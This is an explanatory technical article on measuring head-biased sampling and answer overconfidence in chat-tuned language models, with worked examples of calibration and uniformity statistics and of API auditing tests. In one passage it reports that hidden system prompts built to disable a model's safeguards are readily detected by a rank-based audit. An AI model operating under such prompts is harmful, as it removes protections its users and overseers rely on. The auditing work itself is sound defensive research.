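# Head-biased sampling in instruction-tuned language models and its link to overconfidence

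## What do head bias, calibration and overconfidence mean for a language model?

A language model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and a chatbot writes its replies by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. Head-biased sampling is the tendency to pick the most likely pieces more often than they would come up under some reference set of probabilities. Overconfidence is a separate fault, in which a model's confidence in its answers exceeds the rate at which they are correct. Researchers have reported both in models trained to follow instructions. One hypothesis is that both arise because the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant shifts probability towards options that were already likely.

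Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models because their developers publish the trained parameters, which lets anyone read the models' probabilities directly. Closed commercial models expose few or none of these probabilities, so extending a finding to them usually requires an extra assumption.

### From a context to a token

The pieces of text are tokens, meaning words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, separates the computing of probabilities from the choosing of a word. The network reads the context, which is everything written so far, and computes one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities that sum to 1:

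probability of token v = exp(z_v) / sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u

A language model's next-token distribution gives each possible next token a probability. The few most probable tokens are the head, and the many improbable ones are the tail. The software draws a token at random from this distribution, which Aboulalaâ compares to throwing a dart at a line. Each token covers a stretch of the line whose length equals its probability, and the software picks the token that the dart hits. It then adds that token to the context, and the network computes a new distribution.

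Software can also reshape the distribution before the draw. Temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, deletes the others and rescales what is left. Suppose that a model had only five candidates to follow "The soup was":

| Next token | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p with p = 0.9 |
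|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 50% | 72.5% | 35.1% | 54.3% |
| cold | 25% | 18.1% | 24.8% | 27.2% |
| good | 17% | 8.4% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| thick | 5% | 0.7% | 11.1% | 0% |
| purple | 3% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0% |

A low temperature shifts probability to the head and leaves almost none in the tail, though no token's probability reaches zero. Top-p removes the tail but keeps the proportions within the head the same, so "hot" stays twice as likely as "cold". The temperature of 0.5 in the table squares every probability before rescaling. This is an example of sharpening, which means moving probability from less likely options to more likely ones.

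Two standard quantities describe the effect. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. In the original column, it is 0.69 for "hot" and 3.51 for "purple", in units called nats. Entropy is the expected surprisal of a token sampled from the distribution. It is 1.25 nats in the original column and 0.80 after sharpening.

Developers sharpen and truncate the distribution to keep the model from sampling implausible tokens. In an example from Aboulalaâ, these tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the model will almost certainly sample at least one, which can derail the rest of the text because the model conditions on its own output. But a study of head bias should sample at temperature 1 with no truncation, or it will partly measure the effect of these settings. In practice, researchers compromise. Yang, Li and Holtzman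 (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, sampled at temperature 1 but kept a mild top-p of 0.9, partly so that the models without chat training would write coherently.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model's parameters to lower its average surprisal on a very large body of existing text. This objective rewards matching the frequencies in that text. If a word follows a certain kind of context 45% of the time, the best prediction gives it a probability of 45%, and a model that always wrote the word would over-represent it. The objective does not measure truth, so high probability means, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "typical, not correct".

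Post-training covers everything after that and turns the base model into a chat-tuned (or instruction-tuned) one. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a common recipe with three phases. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training, but on pairs of prompts and good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains on pairs of responses, making the one marked as better more likely relative to the other. DPO is a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model, fitted to people's preferences, scores the language model's responses. In the last phase, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a fixed rule checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning train the model to give better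 responses, and no longer to match how often people write a given continuation.

The line between "base" and "post-trained" models is blurred because some base models have already been trained on the kind of text used in post-training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and checkpoints for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo unusually useful for studying this question. After the main pretraining run, they trained the base model on another 100 billion tokens, in a stage they call midtraining, and deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning. Comparing a chat-tuned model with a base model like this probably understates how far the chat-tuned model has moved from plain text prediction.

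### Head bias needs a yardstick

Judging whether a model is head-biased requires comparing its output with a reference distribution. A model that writes "hot" 70% of the time writes it too often only if the reference gives "hot" a lower probability. The literature uses three such references, and they can lead to different conclusions.

Researchers most often use the base model as the reference, giving both models the same context and comparing their probabilities for the next token. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) made an early version of this comparison using ranks. A chat-tuned model wrote a full reply, always taking its top token, and the researchers looked up where the base model ranked each of those tokens in the same position. Ranks show whether the two models agree on the most likely tokens, but the probabilities are needed to tell whether the chat-tuned model writes a token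 half the time or nine times in ten when the base model gives it 50%.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at each token for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without chat formatting. The same model's distribution can be extremely concentrated or fairly spread out depending on the text and format, so a claim of head bias has to specify both, as well as the reference model.

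A model's samples can also be compared with human answers. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, did this for 2,687 passages, using a dataset in which about 40 people had supplied the next word for each passage. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Two separate groups of people differed by 0.42 on average. GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, differed from people by 0.64, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) by 0.76. The distance measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so these figures alone do not show that the models favoured the head.

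Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, do get a direction, by asking whether a model's entropy on its own writing equals its average surprisal on human writing. Base models came out with too much entropy, and the excess grew as the generated text got longer. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and in the largest models it overshot and left too little. A chat-tuned model can thus be more concentrated than its base and still not be too concentrated by the standard of human text. (These researchers call a model with too little entropy "overconfident". That usage involves no right or wrong answers, and the word is kept here for answers.)

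The remaining standard of comparison is a distribution stated in the prompt. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, to output one of two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The model gave the more likely option in all 200 separate calls.

Suppose a prompt asks for A 70% of the time and B 30%. The base model gives A a probability of 55%, and the chat-tuned model gives it 70%. The chat-tuned model is then head-biased by 15 points relative to its base, even though it matches the requested target exactly. Something similar may have happened in one comparison by Jang and colleagues, where the base version of Llama-3.1-8B missed a 70/30 target by a total variation distance of 0.15 and the chat-tuned version missed it by only 0.02. But this distance doesn't show whether the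 base model erred towards A or B, and the chat-tuned version did worse than its base on the other four targets.

Head bias in the strict sense requires the extra probability to go to the head of the reference distribution, but a chat-tuned model can also concentrate probability on a token that its base model did not favour. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that chat models gave their top token 66% of the probability on average, compared with 28% for base models and an ideal of 23% on that dataset. However, the base and chat versions had the same top token in only 48% of cases. In the rest, part of the apparent sharpening must be a change in which token ranks first, and low entropy alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

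### Calibration for tokens and for answers

Calibration is how closely probabilities match how often the events occur. For tokens, good calibration means that about 30% of the tokens to which a model gives a 30% probability turn out to be the next token in real text. Base models are typically well calibrated in this sense (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*). For answers, it means that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are correct.

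The probability a model gives to a particular wording is nearly the same as the probability it gives to an answer on a multiple-choice question, where the whole answer is a single letter. The two differ on an open question, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. If those phrasings had probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, none would be above 40%, but the model would be giving the same answer 90% of the time.

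The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. In the notation of Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, who use ten bins of equal width:

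ECE = sum over bins m of (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in the bin and N the number overall. Ten invented answers, which happen to fall into three of the bins, give this:

| Bin | Confidence of each answer, and result | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.96 right, 0.94 wrong, 0.92 right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
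| 0.7–0.8 | 0.78 right, 0.76 wrong, 0.74 right, 0.72 wrong | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.56 right, 0.54 right | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.27. The model is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest, and ECE counts both as error. Average confidence is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.70, so overall overconfidence is only 0.09. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so a paper that reports only a high ECE has not shown that its model is overconfident.

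ECE also assumes that each question has one right answer, so it can mislead when there are several. Ilia and Aziz scored next-word predictions against the single word in the original passage. GPT-2 had an ECE of 0.02, while the distribution of human guesses had an ECE of 0.14. By that measure GPT-2 is better calibrated than people, even though the goal was for the model to match the variety of human guesses. ECE suits factual questions but is a poor guide to open-ended writing, where head bias is often easiest to see.

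### Three things called confidence

All of this assumes we already have a confidence score. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 ways of getting one and sorts them into three families.

*Answer probability* is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Researchers often take the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long answers are not penalised for length. This measure requires access to the model's probabilities.

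*Agreement* measures confidence by sampling many replies to the same question. If eight of ten replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.8. This works on closed models too, though *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness.

*Stated confidence* is a percentage, or a phrase such as "very high", that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

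There are hybrids. One asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and reads off the probability of the token "true".

These scores differ by more than noise, and the same answers from the same model can look underconfident or overconfident depending on the text before them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open-weight chat models on four question sets. It held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text when measuring the answer's probability. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence figure. The bare-question scores were below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the original-prompt scores were above accuracy in all 20.

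Sharpening also affects the three scores differently. Answer probability and agreement both come from the distribution over answers, so concentrating that distribution on its top answer raises them directly. A stated percentage is something the model also generates as text, so sharpening might make it write "90%" more consistently without raising the figure.

### The hypothesis as three claims

"Chat training sharpens the model, and that is why it is overconfident" packs several statements into one sentence. Evidence can support some of them and not others:

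1. **Over-selection:** chat-tuned models choose likely tokens more often than a stated reference distribution warrants.
2. **Causation:** post-training produces this over-selection.
3. **Shared origin:** the same change in probabilities makes the models overconfident in their answers.

A researcher can check for over-selection without labels showing which answers are correct. The check requires the tokens that the model chose and the probabilities that the reference gave them, and it works on any text, including stories and small talk. The result may hold for one reference but not another.

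Testing whether training concentrates a model's output distribution requires comparing checkpoints from before and after each training stage, not just observing the final chat model. The checkpoints should be run on the same prompts in the same format, because format alone can change entropy.

Shared origin is the hardest to establish. Over-selection and overconfidence could occur in the same model without it, because post-training changes many things at once and could produce each separately. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In three pairs of base and chat-tuned models, instruction tuning consistently raised confidence in answers while accuracy changed little. The models' explanations for their answers became more alike, but the variety of vocabulary rose in some cases and fell in others. The researchers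 concluded that confidence and diversity capture distinct effects.

Testing whether head bias and overconfidence share an origin also requires labels, because overconfidence depends on how often the model is correct. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to their answers, with 90% on the top choice every time. If one is right on 90% of the questions and the other on 60%, only the second is overconfident, but the probabilities alone can't distinguish them.

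## How can head bias be measured without knowing which answers are correct?

Because head bias concerns only which tokens a model chooses, measuring it requires no answer key. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the chat-tuned model a prompt, let it write a reply at temperature 1 with no truncation, and keep the exact tokens.
2. Feed the prompt and the reply to the reference model. It reads the reply instead of writing its own, and it computes a full next-token distribution at every position.
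3. At each position, look up the probability that the reference gave to the token the chat-tuned model chose.
4. Compare these probabilities with the ones that the reference's own samples would get in the same contexts.

The last step needs no extra sampling, because the reference distribution determines the average properties of its samples. The procedure uses only the chat-tuned model's choices, not its probabilities.

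Suppose that in some context the reference considers five tokens, and that the chat-tuned model chooses the next token 1,000 times:

| Token | Reference probability | Expected count | Observed count | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 500 | 734 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.25 | 250 | 183 | 1.386 |
| C | 0.15 | 150 | 66 | 1.897 |
| D | 0.07 | 70 | 14 | 2.659 |
| E | 0.03 | 30 | 3 | 3.507 |

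Four statistics measure how much the chat-tuned model over-selects A. All four also apply to real text, where each position has its own distribution.

### Four statistics

In the formulas, q_t(v) is the probability the reference assigns to token v at position t, y_t is the token the chat-tuned model generated there, and n is the number of tokens scored.

Head excess is the observed share of head tokens minus the expected share:

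head excess = (1/n) × sum over t of [ (1 if y_t is in the head, otherwise 0) − (total q_t of the head) ]

If the head is the single most likely token, the example gives 0.734 − 0.500 = 0.234. If the head is the top two tokens, it gives 0.917 − 0.750 = 0.167. The number means little without the definition of the head, which the researcher should choose before looking at the data.

The surprisal-entropy gap avoids that choice. It subtracts the surprisal that the reference expects from its own samples, which is its entropy H(q_t), from the surprisal of the chosen tokens:

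gap = (1/n) × sum over t of [ −log q_t(y_t) − H(q_t) ]

The mean surprisal in the example is 0.734 × 0.693 + 0.183 × 1.386 + 0.066 × 1.897 + 0.014 × 2.659 + 0.003 × 3.507 = 0.935 nats. The entropy is 1.269 nats, so the gap is −0.334. A negative gap means the text is more predictable under the reference than the reference's own samples would be.

The randomised cumulative rank places each choice on a scale from 0 (the very top of the head) to 1 (the end of the tail):

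u_t = (sum of q_t(v) over all tokens v likelier than y_t) + V_t × q_t(y_t)

V_t is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Tokens with equal probabilities need a fixed order. For A, u falls between 0 and 0.50 and averages 0.25. For B, C, D and E, it averages 0.625, 0.825, 0.935 and 0.985. Weighting these five averages by the observed shares gives a mean of 0.368, compared with 0.500 for samples from the reference.

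The exponent is the power β to which one must raise the reference probabilities, before rescaling them, to fit the observed choices best. The usual fit is by maximum likelihood:

β maximises the sum over t of log [ q_t(y_t)^β / sum over v of q_t(v)^β ]

Squaring the five reference probabilities gives 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.3408. Dividing by that total gives 73.4%, 18.3%, 6.6%, 1.4% and 0.3%. These match the observed shares, so β is 2.

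Since β is 1/T, fitting it is the same as estimating a temperature. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) shows how to do this for any text under any model. At the best fit, the mean surprisal of the chosen tokens equals the mean surprisal expected under the tempered reference. The expected surprisal falls as β rises and equals the entropy at β = 1, so β is above 1 exactly when the gap is negative. The two statistics always agree on the direction of the bias, but β is easier to compare across texts.

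Human writing also provides a baseline for these exponents. With the base version of Qwen3-14B as the reference, Mikhaylovskiy measured average temperatures of 1.06 for Wikipedia text (an exponent of about 0.94), 1.10 for jokes (about 0.91) and 0.92 for Python code (about 1.08). A chat-tuned model with an exponent of 1.08 on Python is therefore no more head-biased than the human-written code in that sample.

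### Where the statistics disagree

The four statistics measure different things, as some invented cases with the same reference distribution show:

| Draws of A / B / C / D / E | Head excess | Gap | Mean cumulative rank | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 250 / 150 / 70 / 30 (matches the reference) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 734 / 183 / 66 / 14 / 3 (worked example) | 0.23 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 2.00 |
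| 556 / 278 / 166 / 0 / 0 (tail removed) | 0.06 | −0.18 | 0.45 | 1.43 |
| 600 / 140 / 80 / 50 / 130 (more A and more E) | 0.10 | +0.08 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 0 / 1,000 / 0 / 0 / 0 (always B) | −0.50 | +0.12 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

When the chat-tuned model over-selects both A and E, head excess and cumulative rank indicate a bias toward the head, while the gap and the exponent indicate a bias toward the tail. Surprisal weights rare tokens heavily, and E came up more than four times as often as the reference predicted. A paper that reports only one of these measures could reach either conclusion, depending on which one it uses.

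The model that always picks B has no variety in its answers, yet it falls on the tail side by every statistic because B is not the reference's top answer.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, use an identity that explains this. The mean surprisal of one model's text under another is a cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the writer + KL divergence of the writer from the reference

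KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is never negative. In the worked example, the observed shares have an entropy of 0.794 nats and a divergence of 0.141, which add up to the mean surprisal of 0.935. A negative gap therefore means the writer's entropy is below the reference's by more than the divergence. A positive gap does not mean the writer's entropy is higher. For example, the model that always picks B has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 1.386.

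Franca and Tong criticise judging text by its surprisal alone. They wrote a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a corpus. Its output is gibberish, but its perplexity (the exponential of mean surprisal) was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of human text from the same corpus and better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained text generator. Once a model has picked up the loop, it gives high probability to the next token, so its entropy is low as well as its surprisal. Subtracting the entropy should therefore remove most of this effect, which is a good reason to use the gap instead of raw surprisal.

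### Why the cumulative rank is uniform

The cumulative rank reverses Aboulalaâ's dart throw. It is a random point within the stretch of the line covered by the token that the dart hit. With the tokens sorted from most to least likely, A covers 0 to 0.50, B covers 0.50 to 0.75, and so on up to E, which covers 0.97 to 1.

If the samples follow the reference, the chosen token is token k with probability q_k, and V spreads that probability evenly over a stretch of length q_k. The density on that stretch is q_k / q_k = 1. The same is true of every stretch, so u is uniform between 0 and 1.

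If the chat-tuned model chooses token k with a different probability p_k, the density on that stretch becomes p_k / q_k. A histogram of cumulative ranks therefore shows the factor by which the model over-selects or under-selects each part of the reference distribution. In the worked example, the height is 1.47 from 0 to 0.50, then falls to 0.73, 0.44, 0.20 and, at the end of the tail, 0.10.

If the reference generated the text, the cumulative ranks are independent of one another, even though the tokens are not. The argument above holds for any context, so u_t is uniform whatever came before it, and the earlier ranks don't help predict the next one. Rammal, Zhou and Diggavi (2024), in *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility*, used this property, known as Rosenblatt's transformation, to judge whether a model could have generated a dataset. They ordered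 tokens by vocabulary index, which also gives uniform values but doesn't show whether a deviation is toward the head or the tail. When tokens are sorted from most to least probable, a concentration of values near 0 indicates head bias.

They also tested whether the values were independent, since text from another source can have a flat histogram by coincidence. For example, a chat-tuned model could produce a flat histogram by favouring the head in some passages and the tail in others. One test splits the sequence into groups of consecutive values, keeps the largest value in each group, and checks whether those maxima have the distribution that independent uniform values would give.

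### How much text the comparison needs

In 1,000 draws from the reference itself, the head excess would typically differ by chance from its expected value by about 0.016, the gap by 0.023 and the mean cumulative rank by 0.009. In the worked example, all three differ from their expected values by more than 14 times these amounts. The estimated exponent of 2 has a standard error of about 0.07.

Real text has a different distribution at every position, and each one depends on the text so far. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, proved that the average surprisal still settles down. If model A wrote a text of N tokens, the text's average surprisal under A (its log-perplexity) is close to A's average entropy over the same contexts. If another source B wrote it, the average surprisal is close to the cross-entropy of B and A. For text that A wrote,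 with a vocabulary of K tokens, the bound is:

probability that |gap| ≥ t is at most 2 × exp[ −(N × t / (2 × c × log K)) × min(1, t / (c × log K)) ], where c = 4√2 / log 2

The proof relies on each term of the gap having an expected value of zero given the text before it, which makes the terms a martingale difference sequence. The test attributes the text to A when the size of the gap is below a chosen threshold. It can fail if B differs from A but has a cross-entropy equal to A's entropy, so the theorem has to exclude that case by assumption.

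The bound shrinks exponentially with the length of the text, but it is very loose. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a gap of a third of a nat, it guarantees an error below 5% only after hundreds of thousands of tokens. A normal approximation for the distribution in the worked example requires fewer than 20 tokens. The theorem shows that the method is sound for dependent text, but in practice researchers compute error bars by resampling.

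### The rank-based uniformity test

Companies that sell API access to open-weight models have an incentive to serve a cheaper version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) turns the uniformity property into a check for this. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the API has the same distribution over responses as an authentic copy of the model running on the auditor's own machine.

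The auditor sends each prompt to the API once and to the local copy 100 times. Every response then gets a single score, its log-rank, which is the average logarithm of its tokens' positions in the local model's ranking. Zhu and colleagues compared five candidate scores, including log-likelihood and entropy, and this one separated models best. The API response's rank among the m local responses is:

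r_i = (1/m) × [ (number of local responses with a lower score) + U_i × (number with the same score) ]

U_i is again a random number between 0 and 1. If the two models are the same, the ranks are approximately uniform. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the n ranks, sorted from smallest to largest, are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i) ]²

The test rejects the null hypothesis when its statistic is so large that it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The same statistic works on token-level cumulative ranks. In the worked example, the statistic is about 22, above the 5% cutoff of about 0.46.

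Zhu and colleagues routed a varying fraction of requests to a substitute model and averaged the detection rate over all fractions from 0 to 1. With 100 prompts and replies of at most 30 tokens, the average for models compressed to 4 bits was 0.64 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.59 for Mistral-7B and 0.39 for Gemma-2-9B. Compression to 8 bits was rarely detected, with averages between 0.05 and 0.13. Hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with averages from 0.86 to 0.90. On live services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B from two providers in over 96% of trials, compared with 9% for the same model on a different type of graphics card.

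This sensitivity is a drawback for measuring head bias, since the test responds to any difference. It detected fine-tuning on just 500 examples within the first pass through the data, so it would almost always reject the hypothesis that a chat-tuned model matches its base. The statistic also squares the deviations, which removes their direction. Five ranks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60 give ω² = 0.36, and so do their mirror images, 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. In the first set the responses are closer to the head than the reference's own, and in the second they are further into the tail. A histogram of the ranks would show this difference.

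Even the histogram describes whole responses. An excess of low ranks means that the responses overall consist of unusually likely tokens, but it doesn't show whether the model favors the head slightly throughout or strongly in a few places. The token-level statistics are better suited to distinguishing these cases.

### An earlier use on human text

A few years earlier, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) applied almost the same cumulative score to human writing in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*. They asked whether a top-p set with p = 0.9 contains the next word 90% of the time. They ran OPT, a family of base models from Meta, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. For each word, they added up the probabilities of all tokens at least as likely as the one that occurred, which is the cumulative rank with V fixed at 1.

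The 90% quantile of these scores is the value of p at which a top-p set contains the right word 90% of the time. At every coverage level they tried, p had to be higher than the coverage level. They concluded that the models put more probability on the head than human text warrants, and that larger models were moderately worse. The gap was largest where the models' entropy was lowest.

Some of that discrepancy probably comes from fixing V at 1. If the reference in the worked example generated the text itself, its probabilities would be exactly right. The scores for the five tokens would then be 0.50, 0.75, 0.90, 0.97 and 1.00, and the 80% quantile would be 0.90, so the method would classify a perfectly calibrated model as too concentrated. This distortion is largest when one token has most of the probability, which is also where Ravfogel and colleagues found the largest discrepancy. A real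 effect may well remain, since they also observed that the models spread their probability over too few function words, but measuring its size would have required the randomised version.

### Decoding settings

Factors unrelated to training can distort all of the statistics, most obviously the settings used to generate the text. The observed counts in the worked example match what the reference itself would produce at a temperature of 0.5. Statistics computed from the text can't be used to determine whether post-training or the temperature setting caused the sharpening.

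Truncation is easier to recognise. The "tail removed" row in the table of invented cases shows what the reference would produce with top-p at 0.9, a setting that many studies treat as mild. This creates a gap of −0.18 and an exponent of 1.43 without any change to the model. But truncation leaves the histogram of cumulative ranks flat up to 0.9 and empty beyond that, whereas sharpening makes it slope downwards.

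If the only available replies were sampled at a lower temperature or from a truncated distribution, the researcher can have the reference model generate its own replies under the same settings and score them the same way. Those scores measure the effect of the settings, and only the difference between them and the chat-tuned model's scores can be due to the chat-tuned model. This control is worth running even at temperature 1 without truncation, because the reference model's own replies should then score 0, 0, 0.50 and 1 on the four statistics, and any other result points to a bug.

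The exponent is not a usable measure at very low temperatures. Mikhaylovskiy had models generate text at known temperatures and then estimated those temperatures from the text. The estimates were mostly accurate in the middle of the range but not near zero, where different settings produce the same text. If the chat-tuned model picks the reference's top token at every position, the best-fitting exponent is infinite.

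Commercial APIs often apply settings that they don't document. *API-TAIL* (2026), another method for catching model substitution, addresses this problem. The paper found that one model developer's own endpoint appeared to apply a presence penalty of about 1.5, which lowers the score of any token that has already occurred. Such a penalty pushes the model towards less likely tokens and so can hide head bias. The paper also found that the rank-based uniformity test, when calibrated to tolerate a range of legitimate settings, could no longer detect an endpoint that used a different model for 10% of 200 requests.

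*API-TAIL* accounts for the settings by fitting one effective temperature to the whole batch of responses and then looking for individual responses that still seem unusual. An auditor wants to remove the effect of this temperature, but it is close to what a head-bias study wants to measure, because it estimates 1/β with each response weighted equally. A head-bias study therefore can't use this correction, which would remove the head bias along with the effect of the settings.

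### Templates and tokenisers

Chat-tuned models normally receive prompts inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five chat-tuned models the same instructions with and without the template on nine tasks. Replies were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average semantic distance between completions of the same short story was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without. The template also lowered the entropy of the next-token distribution early in the reply.

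If a researcher gives the chat-tuned model the template but gives the reference model only the bare instruction, the comparison mixes the effects of training and format. Giving both models the template doesn't fully solve this, since a base model may have been trained on few or no template markers and could respond to them unpredictably. The researcher can run both models in both formats and report all four results. A head bias that appears only with the template is a narrower finding than one that also appears in plain text.

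Tokenisers cause a different problem. A chat-tuned model and its base usually split text in the same way, but models from different families often don't, so their token probabilities aren't comparable. One remedy, explained in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), is to compare probabilities over strings of bytes, which don't depend on the tokeniser. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) proves that a token-based model has a statistically equivalent byte-level version. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) converts byte probabilities into probabilities over another model's tokens, using an approximation to keep the calculation manageable. However, the head of a byte distribution differs from the head of a token distribution, so exponents and head excesses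 from the two analyses shouldn't go in the same table.

A mismatch can occur even with a single tokeniser. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that many token sequences decode to the same text, but the tokeniser always produces the same one. If a model generates a word as two unusual tokens and the researcher saves only the text, tokenising it again gives a sequence the model never generated. Saving the token IDs avoids this. Small formatting changes also matter. Zhu and colleagues traced one apparent substitution to an API that dropped the space at the start of each reply. The missing space raised the detection rate of a rival character-based test from 0.21 to 1.00, while the rate for their own test stayed at 0.19.

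### Dependence between tokens and unusual contexts

The cumulative ranks are independent only if the text was sampled from the reference model. If the chat-tuned model differs from it, the deviations within a reply tend to go together, since a reply that starts with a stock phrase may well continue similarly. A thousand tokens from ten replies then contain much less information than a thousand tokens from a thousand replies, and error bars that treat every token as a separate observation are too narrow. The standard remedy is to resample whole prompts. Ravfogel and colleagues instead repeated their analysis with just one word from each sentence and got similar results.

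Most positions in a text have few plausible next tokens. If the reference gives its top token 99%, the head excess there can't be more than 0.01. An average over all positions can therefore look small even when the bias is large at the few positions where the model had alternatives. Grouping positions by the reference's entropy, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, shows the bias at those positions separately. With an open-weight chat-tuned model, researchers can also reduce the noise by using its full distribution at each position instead of the one token it chose.

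The contexts are harder to deal with because, after the first few words, the reference model is conditioned on text that the chat-tuned model generated, and it might never have generated anything similar. Its probabilities can then be odd, and a few odd tokens can dominate the gap. A token with a reference probability of one in a million has a surprisal of 13.8 nats. In the worked example, that token would cancel out the gap from nearly 38 ordinary tokens, but it would cancel out the shift in cumulative rank from fewer than four, because cumulative rank can't go above 1.

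Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, clipped extreme token scores to limit their influence on detectors of machine-written text, which use many of the same quantities as head-bias measures. Clipping improved all seven detectors they tried when human passages replaced 20% of the machine's text. A head-bias study that clips surprisal must also replace the entropy with the expected value of the clipped surprisal. Otherwise, the gap between surprisal and entropy will no longer average zero on text sampled from the reference model.

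Models also adapt to the text in their context. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model take over a conversation that another had begun. The second model's replies moved strongly towards the style of the earlier turns, and the effect was still there six turns later. A base model reading a long chat reply may similarly start to predict the chat-tuned model's habits, which would make the measured head bias shrink as the reply goes on. Plotting the statistics by position would reveal this. Using human-written passages as the contexts and having the chat-tuned model choose only the next token avoids the problem, but it measures the model outside its normal use, so it makes sense to report both measurements.

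### Models that return only text

An open-weight reference model can score text from a closed chat model, but the right reference is the chat model's own base model, which its developer has seldom released. Scoring GPT-4o's replies under a Llama base model mixes the effect of OpenAI's post-training with every other difference between the two families. Mikhaylovskiy tested how well one model can estimate the temperature of another's text. The estimates were reasonable within the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, but for some other pairs they had little or no correlation with the true temperature. An exponent of 1.5 measured across families is therefore weak evidence of head bias.

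Some closed models return the probabilities of their chosen tokens. For those that don't, one can estimate probabilities by sending the same context many times and counting the next tokens. Radvand and colleagues found that in most settings their attribution test worked nearly as well with 1,000 samples per position as with exact probabilities. Taking that many samples is expensive for more than a few positions. Counting also assigns a probability of zero to any token that didn't come up, which is a serious problem for a study of the tail.

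Testing with short answers takes fewer tokens. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) repeats simple questions to two endpoints and compares the answer frequencies with a chi-squared test. Like the rank-based test, this detects a difference but not its direction, though the answer counts can be inspected to find it. If no suitable reference model is available, the prompt can state the target distribution, as in the 70/30 experiment by Jang and colleagues.

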